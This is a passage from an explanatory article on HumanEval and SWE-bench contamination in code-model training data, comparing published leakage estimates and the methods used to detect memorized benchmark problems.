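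This defence works for only part of HumanEval. A model that remembers how to test for primes can use that knowledge in many programs, but HumanEval's definition of a "happy" string is arbitrary, and remembering it doesn't help outside the test. Coincidence also can't explain close copies such as the `x_or_y` exercise. Low counts of leaked items in some training sets would strengthen the defence, but we couldn't tell from them how many of the remaining matches are coincidences.

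The main reply is that an employer can learn little about how a model will handle unfamiliar work from even an accurate score on common exercises. Programmers spend much of their time on requirements specific to one company or large codebase, with no standard answer to remember. Two models could both score 90% on HumanEval, one by recalling solutions and the other by working them out, and the second would be far more useful for this work.

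HumanEval also leaves out much of what makes code good. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) credit HumanEval and similar benchmarks with making evaluation practical, but point out that code can pass the tests and still be insecure or hard to maintain. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 descriptions of 600 functions from real projects, and automatic checkers found defects in the code it wrote for about two thirds of them. They chose functions that tend to cause problems, so the rate for ordinary code would probably be lower.

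### What HumanEval is still good for in 2026

HumanEval takes little compute to run, and new scores can be compared with published results going back to 2021. That suits evaluators of small models such as EngGPT2 and researchers comparing training methods or prompts. Both groups still use it in 2026.

Developers of base models especially need tests that take little compute. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a three-month project to train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, with resources for only one full-length run. The team ran dozens of evaluations on every intermediate version. After the same amount of training, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot and 56.8 in the main run, so the team could see long before training finished that its changes were helping. A score that is consistently five points too high does little harm when developers use it to compare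 versions of their own model.

The team still didn't trust these scores to rank models, because further training can change the order. It gave competing base models the same light fine-tuning and compared them again. Its own model kept its place, behind one larger model and ahead of two others.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found a problem even with comparing techniques on a single model, which seems safer still because the training data is the same. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving the code that four models generate, using HumanEval+ as one of the tests. On the two models that were most often correct without help, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score. One technique, in which the model revises its code in response to warnings from an automatic checker, lowered it by up to 9.9 points. On programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique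 changed the score by more than chance could explain.

Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and on which models already score close to the maximum. A technique that makes a model rewrite its first answer could spoil a correct solution that the model had memorized. A model near the maximum also has more room to fall than to rise. The contest result is weaker evidence than the HumanEval+ losses, since finding no significant change doesn't prove that the techniques had no effect. But a researcher who used only HumanEval+ might have rejected techniques that do no harm on new problems.

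For the strongest models, the more basic problem is saturation, meaning their scores are too close together to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old, as HumanEval now is, and 42.9% for those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. For instance, a new model that solved only 60% of HumanEval would clearly be far behind the best.

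A missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, though developers often drop saturated tests from their announcements. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, and that developers may also omit tests because of cost or marketing.

A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails eight problems. With one attempt per problem, a rival would have to solve at least six of those eight, without failing any others, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A rival that solved five of the eight and failed no others would score 98%. But if the two models were equally good, all five differences would favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

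## How much of HumanEval is in training data

Published estimates of how many HumanEval problems are in a model's training data range from 2% to 25%. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) found 3 of the 164 problems (1.8%) in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) found 31 (18.9%) in The Stack, the collection of GitHub code that StarCoder was trained on. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) put the figure for GPT-4 at 25%.

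These researchers didn't all search the same data, and they also counted different things. Some looked for the text of a problem, some for code like its solution, and others for any exercise that asks for the same function. To show how much this matters, here is `incr_list` again with its solution, followed by a copy in which someone has renamed the function and its variables:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
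    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
    return [i + 1 for i in l]

def add_one(numbers: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    >>> add_one([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
    return [n + 1 for n in numbers]
```

A person would see at once that the second is a copy, but several of the standard checks would miss it.

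### Shared runs of text

The simplest check is to search for a run of words or characters that a test problem shares with the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a year before HumanEval existed. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI ignored capitalization and punctuation and searched for shared runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark.

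The match length matters even for a problem as small as `incr_list`. Without the solution, every run of 13 words includes the function's name, so a 13-word rule would miss the renamed copy. An 8-word rule would catch it, because both versions contain the words "list return list with elements incremented by 1".

For GPT-4, OpenAI deleted everything except letters and digits, picked three random 50-character strings from each problem, and counted the problem as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. This method catches copies with different spacing or indentation. It misses a copy with `incr_list` renamed, because only 41 characters separate the two uses of that name, and a 50-character string can't fit between them.

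The check can also flag a problem that isn't in the data. The phrase "Write a function that takes a list of integers and returns the" has 51 letters, enough to produce a match between two unrelated exercises. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error. It searched only the data from GPT-4's initial training and didn't explicitly check the much smaller set it used to tune the model afterwards. Many code models are trained on synthetic exercises at that later stage.

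Singh and colleagues compared several rules for detecting contamination on 13 benchmarks, using the training data of two families of open models, Llama 1 and Pythia. Rules missed contamination associated with higher scores if they required matches longer than 8 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads, often shorter than a word) or ignored text that appeared only a few times in the training data.

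The results also depended on how a rule combined several matches in one problem. On HumanEval, counting only the longest matching run gave a significant link between overlap and scores for all seven models, while adding up all the matching runs gave one for only two to five. A likely reason is that short stock phrases from unrelated sources can add up to a large overlap.

### Similar files

Zhou and colleagues also wanted to catch copies with small changes. They compared each problem in HumanEval and other Python benchmarks with 12 million Python files in StarCoder's training data. Their check counts the pairs of neighbouring words in each text and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

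J = (pairs in both texts) / (distinct pairs in either text)

It flags a problem and a file as a possible match if J is above 0.7. If we treat any unbroken string of letters, digits and underscores as a word, `incr_list` with its solution and the renamed copy each have 23 distinct pairs. They share 13, so J is 13/33, or 0.39, and the check would miss the copy.

Calculating J for every problem and every file would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues first use a shortcut called MinHash, which replaces each text with a short list of numbers. Each number comes from a different scrambling function, which turns every word pair in the text into a number, and only the smallest is kept. Two texts get the same smallest number from a function with probability J, so the lists of similar texts agree in many places.

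The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, divides each list into bands and selects two texts for a full comparison only if at least one whole band is identical. With b bands of r numbers each, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, for example, two texts with J = 0.7 would get a full comparison 97% of the time, and two texts with J = 0.39 would get one only 17% of the time.

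Two experienced programmers then classified each flagged pair as an exact copy, an equivalent program, a related program or an unrelated one. A third settled any disagreements. Across all 83 benchmarks, the programmers rejected about 70% of the flagged pairs. For HumanEval, the automatic step flagged only three pairs, and the programmers confirmed all three.

Those three matches are therefore very likely real, but the method could easily have missed others because it compares a single problem with a whole file. If a file contained an exact copy of `incr_list` and ten other distinct word pairs, J would be 23/33, slightly below 0.7. A file containing all 164 problems would score far below 0.7 for each one.

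The method works better when each item has its own file. Zhou and colleagues found all 40 programs from QuixBugs, a bug-fixing benchmark, in StarCoder's data because it included a repository with a copy of the benchmark, presumably with one program per file. They acknowledge that the automatic step may have missed some leaks.

### Similar solutions

Riddell and colleagues searched inside files, because one file can contain many functions, and looked for each problem's reference solution instead of its description. They moved a window the length of the solution through the code one character at a time. At each position, they calculated the edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that would turn one piece of code into the other, and converted it to a similarity score out of 100. The solution to `incr_list` has 25 characters. The closest 25 characters in the renamed copy differ in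 four places, for a score of 84.

For each problem, they kept the 500 closest pieces of code and compared them with the solution again, this time using Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. Dolos converts code to a syntax tree, which represents its structure without variable and function names, and measures how much two trees have in common. The renamed solution has the same structure as the original, so it should score 100.

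Dolos misses commented-out code, which the edit distance still catches, so Riddell and colleagues took the higher of the two scores and counted a problem as seen if it was 100. Running Dolos on everything would have been too slow. They estimated that searching The Stack's Python files for MBPP's solutions alone would take 520,000 hours of processor time.

By this standard, The Stack contained solutions to 31 HumanEval problems. The Pile, an older public training set, contained solutions to 20 (12.2%), and 16 problems had solutions in both.

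A score of 100 is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds. HumanEval's prompts include the function signature, so some solutions are just a single common line. Two of the solutions that Riddell and colleagues found in The Stack are `return x + y` and `return len(string)`, which many programmers must have written without having heard of HumanEval.

The tree comparison can also match code that does something else. One HumanEval problem asks whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers, and its solution is `return n%2 == 0 and n >= 8`. The code in The Stack that was counted as a perfect match checks whether one number equals 7 and another is at least 5. Riddell and colleagues show a match for each of the 18 HumanEval problems they found ten or more times in The Stack, and about half of these matches are clearly code for some other task.

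They acknowledge these false matches but describe their figures as a minimum, because a problem can have many correct solutions and they searched for only one. They also searched only The Stack's Python code, so they couldn't have found a solution in Java. These are good reasons to think they missed some problems, but with so many coincidental matches, the number of real copies could still be lower than 31.

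### Similar tasks

A reworded problem with a differently written solution would get past all of these checks. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) describes a method that tries to catch such copies by comparing meanings. An embedding model converts every test problem and training example to a list of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test problem, the method finds the most similar training examples and asks GPT-4 whether any of them is the same problem in different words. This method should easily catch the renamed `incr_list`.

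Yang and colleagues tested this "LLM decontaminator" on 200 pairs, half of them HumanEval problems with rephrased copies and half random. Its F1 score, which combines the share of copies it found with the share of flagged pairs that were copies, was 0.995 out of 1 for copies in Python and 0.97 for translations into C. A search for shared runs of ten words found none of the rephrased copies. They argue that these copies should count as contamination because models fine-tuned on them scored much higher on HumanEval.

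They then searched samples of three large training sets and found matches for 8.5% to 18.9% of HumanEval's problems. They also found matches for 21 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 synthetic exercises that an OpenAI model wrote. The full sets probably contain more matches than the samples, which were only a few gigabytes each.

Some of these matches could easily be coincidences. In one printed example, HumanEval and CodeAlpaca both ask for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, but HumanEval's solution is a single expression and CodeAlpaca's is a loop. In another, both functions convert a number to a different base. These are standard exercises, and GPT-4 can detect that two tasks are the same but not whether one author copied the other.

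Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, tried to exclude such cases. TRACER compares the task descriptions in a benchmark with those in a fine-tuning dataset. A language model first rewrites the descriptions in a standard format, so that differences in style matter less. TRACER then compares their embeddings, treating pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 as identical and pairs at 0.6 or below as unrelated. A language model labels the pairs in between as functionally identical, nearly identical, shared logic (different tasks that need the same method) or unrelated.

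Finally, TRACER discards any pair in which one of the tasks is trivial, such as basic arithmetic or a simple list operation. It would almost certainly flag the renamed `incr_list` as identical to the original, then discard the pair because adding 1 to every item in a list is trivial. In Di and colleagues' tests, this step removed about 19% of the pairs that TRACER had flagged.

To compare TRACER with earlier methods, they labelled 540 pairs of tasks by hand. The test problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. In the results below, precision is the share of a method's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that it found:

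| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Riddell and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The comparison favours TRACER because the people labelling the pairs used TRACER's categories. They counted pairs that shared only logic as contaminated, which Yang and colleagues did not design their method to detect. But this explains only part of the method's low recall. Of the 265 contaminated pairs, 128 shared only logic and 137 were identical or nearly identical. A recall of 0.17 means the method found about 45 pairs, so it detected at most a third of the 137. It may therefore have also missed many close variants of HumanEval problems in real training sets.

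Di and colleagues' main results are about the accuracy of these methods, so they don't add a new estimate for HumanEval.

### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates look much less contradictory once we compare what each one counts:

| Researchers | Data searched | What counts as a match | Problems matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StarCoder's Python files | A file almost identical to the problem, confirmed by people | 3 (1.8%) |
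| Yang and colleagues | RedPajama, 16 GB sample | A task that GPT-4 considers the same | 14 (8.5%) |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile, GitHub code | Code with the same text or structure as the solution | 20 (12.2%) |
| Yang and colleagues | StarCoder's data, 2.4 GB sample | A task that GPT-4 considers the same | 26 (15.9%) |
| Yang and colleagues | The Stack, 4 GB sample | A task that GPT-4 considers the same | 31 (18.9%) |
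| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack, 60 GB of Python | Code with the same text or structure as the solution | 31 (18.9%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's initial training data | 50 characters in a row from the problem's text | About 41 (25%) |

The two identical results for The Stack, 31 problems each, are probably a coincidence. Riddell and colleagues searched all the Python code they had for similar solutions, while Yang and colleagues searched a much smaller sample for similar tasks, so the two sets of problems needn't be the same.

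The low count of three may reflect earlier filtering as well as the comparison of whole files. Riddell and colleagues point out that a filter had already removed text matching HumanEval and MBPP from The Stack. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted only the near-copies that survived it, and a developer who trains on GitHub code without such a filter should expect many more.

The Stack contains code from 2015 to 2022, so HumanEval had been public for only about a year when the collection ended. Matton and colleagues found many copies of HumanEval on GitHub in 2024, so a more recent collection would probably contain far more copies than The Stack does, unless its developers removed them.

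Most likely, few exact copies of HumanEval problems remained in StarCoder's training data, but roughly one problem in six had an equivalent exercise or solution there. Many of those equivalents were probably standard exercises or common expressions. Several other models, including WizardCoder, started from StarCoder, so whatever it learned from this data also reached them.

GPT-4's figure is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI can search its training data. A 50-character match is good evidence that part of a problem's text was in the data, though an occasional match may be only a stock phrase. The figure leaves out reworded copies and solutions that appeared without the problem's description.

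### Scores on the matched problems

If seeing a problem helps a model solve it, the model should do better on problems with a match in its training data. OpenAI tested this for GPT-3 by removing the matched questions from each benchmark and comparing the score on the rest with the score on the whole benchmark. Most scores hardly changed, although a quarter of the benchmarks had matches for more than half of their questions. OpenAI concluded that either its check had flagged far too many questions or contamination had little effect.

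OpenAI did the same for GPT-4. The model solved 67.0% of HumanEval and 65.58% of the part without matches. (These scores are for the base model, before OpenAI tuned it with human feedback.) A difference of 1.4 points looks negligible, but removing a quarter of the problems can't change the score much unless the model does far better on that quarter:

full score − unmatched score = matched share × (matched score − unmatched score)

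With 25% of the problems matched, the 1.4-point difference implies that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the matched problems, nearly 6 points above its rate on the others. Only about 41 problems matched, so the 95% interval for that gap is roughly plus or minus 16 points. The result is compatible with both no advantage and a 20-point advantage.

Riddell and colleagues found a much larger gap. StarCoderBase-15.5B, the version of StarCoder before its extra training on Python, solved 30.5% of HumanEval, or 50 problems. When they removed the 31 problems with perfect matches in The Stack, the score fell to 22.6%, or 30 of the remaining 133. The model must have solved 20 of the 31 matched problems, or 64.5%. The 42-point gap between the matched and remaining problems is far too large to be due to chance.

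Exposure could explain this gap, but so could difficulty. A problem whose solution is `return x + y` is more likely than others to have a match in any large collection of code, and a model is also more likely to solve it without having seen it. If the 31 problems were easy enough for a model to solve 20 of them without exposure, removing them would still lower the score from 30.5% to 22.6%.

Matched questions can also be harder than the rest. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4 correctly answered 64% of the matched multiple-choice questions and 84% of the unmatched ones. Training on a question is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at answering it.

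Riddell and colleagues also removed problems with weaker matches. From their figures we can work out how many problems StarCoderBase-15.5B solved at each level of similarity:

| Similarity of the closest code in The Stack | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 20 | 65% |
| Above 90, below 100 | 34 | 15 | 44% |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 | 8% |
| 80 or below | 60 | 12 | 20% |

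The model did best on the problems with the closest matches, as we would expect under either explanation. Chance could account for the slight rise in the last row.

To test whether the problems found in training data were simply easier, Riddell and colleagues checked how a model with different training data did on the same problems. This works well for MBPP because 104 of the 500 problems they used had perfect matches in The Stack, and only 2 of those also had one in The Pile. StarCoderBase-15.5B, trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B, trained on The Pile, solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all 500. The 104 problems weren't generally easier, so something in The Stack probably made StarCoderBase much better at them.

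The same comparison is inconclusive for HumanEval. The Pile has perfect matches for 20 problems, and 16 of these are among the 31 with perfect matches in The Stack. CodeGen-NL had therefore been exposed to about half of the problems that StarCoderBase had, which leaves only 15 for the comparison, too few for a reliable result. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between exposure and scores is independent of difficulty, but their evidence supports this much better for MBPP than for HumanEval.

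Short solutions were not clearly more or less likely to have close matches on MBPP. A short solution doesn't always mean an easy problem. One HumanEval problem describes two groups of n cars driving towards each other and asks how many collisions there will be. The solution is just `return n**2`, but the model has to work out that the number of collisions is n squared.

Having a matching solution in the training data doesn't necessarily help a model solve a problem. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the solution is `return (N - 1)`. StarCoderBase failed it, although matching code appeared at least ten times in The Stack. That code came from other programs, where it had nothing to do with the problem's description.

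Zhou and colleagues had too few confirmed leaks to test the effect on HumanEval, so they used APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from coding websites. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems on a single attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. That ratio probably depends on very few solutions. The model's scores on the leaked problems for one, two and three attempts were 4.4%, 8.9% and 13.3%, which are the scores it would get by solving 6 of 45 problems, each in only one of three attempts. A model that had memorized the solutions would probably have succeeded more consistently. APPS also has three levels of difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare leaked and unleaked problems within each level.

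Singh and colleagues estimate a much larger gain from contamination on HumanEval, 18 points for the largest Llama 1 model. Like OpenAI, they subtracted the score on the unmatched problems from the full score, so differences in difficulty could explain some or all of the gain. Their estimate is also likely to be too high because, for each model and benchmark, they chose the cut-off between matched and unmatched problems that made the gain most statistically significant. This favours cut-offs where chance has made the gain larger.

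## Checking for exposure when the training data is secret

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for HumanEval problems. They can still look for signs of exposure in how a model behaves. Some checks need only the model's answers, while others need the probabilities it gives to each piece of text, which many commercial services don't reveal. All of these checks assume that exposure leaves a visible trace and that nothing else leaves the same one, and either assumption can be wrong.

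### Completing part of a problem

The simplest check is to give a model part of a problem and ask for the rest, as Matton and colleagues did with HumanEval's "happy" string. A model that reproduces an arbitrary definition like this one has almost certainly seen it. Completing predictable text is much weaker evidence. Given the function name `incr_list` and the words "Return list with elements", a model could guess "incremented by 1" without having seen the problem.

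Predictable text can badly distort the results. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They hid either a wrong answer option or the longest content word in the question, asked the model to restore it, and flagged the question if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions, while a web search for copies flagged only 13.8%.

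Reddy M and Karmakar treat a restored word as strong evidence of exposure because a random guess from the whole vocabulary would be right about 0.002% of the time, but the rest of the sentence makes the word much easier to guess. Most people could fill the gap in "Which planet in the solar system is ___ to the Sun?" A fair baseline would be the same models' success on questions written after their training cutoffs. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 72.5% comes from memory.

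### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a whole text of N tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If four tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

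Training lowers a model's perplexity on its training text, so unusually low perplexity on a test problem could indicate exposure. A related measure, Min-k% Prob, uses only the least likely tokens (the bottom 20%, for example), since a model trained on a text should assign relatively high probability even to its unusual words. But some text, such as the line `return x + y`, is so predictable that any competent code model will have low perplexity on it, whether or not it was in the training data.

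Zhou and colleagues could test whether low perplexity identifies leaked benchmark items because they had already searched StarCoder's training data and knew which items were in it. They ranked 1,300 items, half of them leaked, by perplexity under three sizes of StarCoder. If the check worked, most of the items with the lowest perplexity would be leaked ones. But among the lowest 100, the lowest 200 and so on up to 1,000, typically only 40% to 50% were leaked, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. Among items with a perplexity above 10, leaked items were more common than unleaked ones.

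This test was hard because the unleaked items came from pairs that the automatic search had flagged and the programmers had then rejected, so StarCoder had probably seen text much like them too. The items also came from many benchmarks in several languages, and differences between kinds of text could easily hide the effect of exposure. But someone checking a secret training set faces the same difficulties without knowing which items leaked, so a low perplexity on a HumanEval problem is poor evidence that the model has seen it.

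### How much the answers vary

A model that has memorized a solution may keep producing it even when sampling is random. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, turned this into a check that needs only the model's answers. They generate one greedy answer and 50 random ones, then count how many tokens must change to turn each random answer into the greedy one. An answer counts as close if the number of changes is at most 5% of the length of the longest sample, with lengths capped at 100 tokens. The share of close answers is called "peakedness", and the check flags a problem if it is above 1%.

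Suppose a model's greedy answer to `incr_list` is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Here are five invented samples, counting each word, number or symbol as one token:

| Sample | Tokens | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| `return [i + 1 for i in l]` | 10 | 0 |
| `return [i + 1 for i in l]` | 10 | 0 |
| `return [x + 1 for x in l]` | 10 | 2 |
| `return [1 + i for i in l]` | 10 | 2 |
| `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` | 15 | 13 |

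The longest sample has 15 tokens, and 5% of that is 0.75, so only exact matches count as close. Two of the five match, so the peakedness is 0.4 and the check flags the problem. But a model that had never seen `incr_list` could easily produce these samples, because there is an obvious way to write the function.

Dong and colleagues argue that repeated answers are very unlikely without memorization. If a model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.95, it will repeat a particular 100-token answer only about 0.6% of the time, but a 10-token answer about 60% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.99, it will repeat the 100-token answer about 37% of the time. The check therefore becomes less reliable as models get better at programming and more confident in their answers.

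To measure their method's accuracy, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned two code models on HumanEval in various ways and tested how well several methods could distinguish exposed models from unexposed ones on each problem. Their method was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the best alternative, Min-k% Prob. It also held up better when the models had trained on reworded problems with different solutions.

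They then applied it to two versions of ChatGPT with stricter settings. They flagged a problem only if more than 20% of the samples matched the greedy answer exactly. For comparison, they rewrote HumanEval with new function signatures, new examples, and descriptions in German, French and Chinese. They also collected 90 of the easiest Codeforces problems published after the model's training cutoff.

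| Test | ChatGPT version | pass@1 | Problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | June 2023 | 61.3 | 23.8% |
| HumanEval | November 2023 | 72.5 | 41.5% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | June 2023 | 43.0 | 9.8% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | November 2023 | 46.8 | 11.0% |
| New Codeforces problems | June 2023 | 6.2 | 0% |
| New Codeforces problems | November 2023 | 7.9 | 0% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had probably trained on HumanEval and that this contamination was getting worse. That may be right, but the share of flagged problems rises with pass@1 throughout the table. We would expect the same pattern if ChatGPT gave more consistent answers to problems that were easier for it. The Codeforces problems can't distinguish these explanations because ChatGPT failed more than 90% of them. To do that, we would need new problems that ChatGPT could solve as often as HumanEval's.

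The check can also miss exposure completely. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned small models on 32 HumanEval problems, with each problem included up to ten times, and tested whether the checks could tell these problems from 32 others. The table gives the checks' accuracy on the largest model, which has 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and guessing would give 50%.

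| Parameters tuned | Copies of each problem | Variation check | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 6% | 10 | 84% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 52% | 64% |
| All | 10 | 72% | 100% |

With only 64 problems, differences of up to about 12 points from 50% could be chance, but the larger differences are unlikely to be. The variation check worked only after training had made the model repeat itself, while perplexity often detected exposure earlier.

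Differences between the tests may explain why perplexity did so well here and so badly in the test by Zhou and colleagues. Sela's models were trained on the problems at the very end, often many times, and the unexposed problems came from the same benchmark. StarCoder's leaked items were somewhere among 305 million training files. Sela also warns against extending the results to larger models, and the variation check did better than perplexity on the much larger models that Dong and colleagues used. Neither check has a good enough track record to be relied on for a commercial model whose training is unknown.

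### The published order

A model trained on a whole copy of HumanEval may assign problem 13 a higher probability when it follows problem 12. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this to build a test with a known rate of false alarms. They join a benchmark's questions in their published order and record the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Then they shuffle the questions and repeat the measurement many times. If the published order was random and the model was never trained on it, the model should not systematically assign it a higher probability than the shuffled orders.

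The basic version of the test gives

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of shuffled orders and b is how many of them the model finds more probable than the published one. If the published order beats all 99 shuffled ones, p is 1/100, so a result like this would happen only 1% of the time without exposure. A faster version divides the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions, compares the published order with the average shuffled order inside each group, and tests whether the published order tends to win.

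Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, most of them with 500 to 1,000 questions. Their test for exposure detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, but none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, it became reliable when a set appeared around four times. They also applied it to several public models and eight benchmarks, not including HumanEval, and found little evidence of exposure.

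This test protects against false alarms much better than the other checks, but it would have limited use for HumanEval. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so there is far less order to detect than in the planted test sets. The protection also fails if the published order wasn't random. If similar problems were next to each other, for example, a model might give that order a higher probability without having seen the file. The test can only detect copies that keep the problems in sequence, so it could find the complete copies on GitHub but would miss a scattered set of solutions or a collection of reworded exercises. It also requires the model's probabilities.

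### Blocking the likeliest answer

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, try to recover the score that a model would have got without exposure. Their method first measures how uncertain the model is at each token of its greedy answer, using entropy, which is close to zero when a single token has nearly all the probability. It then generates a new answer, forbidding the likeliest token at the first few positions. For HumanEval, the number of positions is

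4 × (1 − average entropy / 2), rounded to a whole number.

An average entropy of 0.2 gives 3.6, so the method blocks four tokens. At an average of 1.0, it blocks two. A model that was about to begin with `return` must now begin another way, perhaps with a loop. This is meant to stop a model that has only memorized the answer, while still letting one that understands the problem solve it.

Hou and colleagues tried this on four models before and after training them on HumanEval for up to 20 rounds. The last two columns below are averages over roughly the final third of that training:

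| Model | Original score | Original, blocked | After training on HumanEval | After training, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 16.5 | 7.3 | 91.3 | 11.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 9.8 | 86.1 | 12.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.1 | 26.8 | 87.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8 | 29.3 | 93.6 | 30.5 |

Blocking brought every heavily exposed model to within five points of its original score, after rises of more than 50 points. But it also lowered the original models' scores by 3 to 9 points, and Hou and colleagues assume those models had not seen the test. A lower score after blocking therefore doesn't show that a model has seen it.

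The bigger problem is that none of these models could solve much more than a third of HumanEval before the extra training. A current model that solves 95% may be confident because it can program, and the method would then block it the most. Its score would probably fall, and we couldn't tell whether the method had blocked memorized answers or ones the model had worked out itself.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

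The main recent case concerns a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. It has to write the change, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and developers soon began quoting scores on it when they announced new models.

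The projects are public, so the tasks and their fixes are easy to find online. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) were in StarCoder's training data, compared with 1.8% of HumanEval by the same method.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported signs of exposure in OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

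OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the task's description, tests and original human-written fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away. People reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

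All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a one-sentence description, about avoiding a database query when a username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the condition from the original fix, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed. It quoted a comment there word for word, along with the four lines of code below it.
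- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It described the bug and reproduced the fix, including the exact patterns for checking usernames and the line numbers.

Gemini's answer is the most convincing because the prompt revealed so little. Claude's is more ambiguous than it looks, because Claude could have learned the lines it quoted from an ordinary copy of Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code before it was written. The `edit_only` case is similar, since Django's release notes mention the parameter. Either model could have gained an advantage on SWE-bench without seeing the benchmark. This kind of exposure is harder to prevent because a developer can filter out a benchmark but is unlikely to want to remove Django from a code model's training data.

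OpenAI's other finding was about faulty tests, and it doesn't depend on exposure. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

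The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed, where we would expect the most faults. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks in this way.

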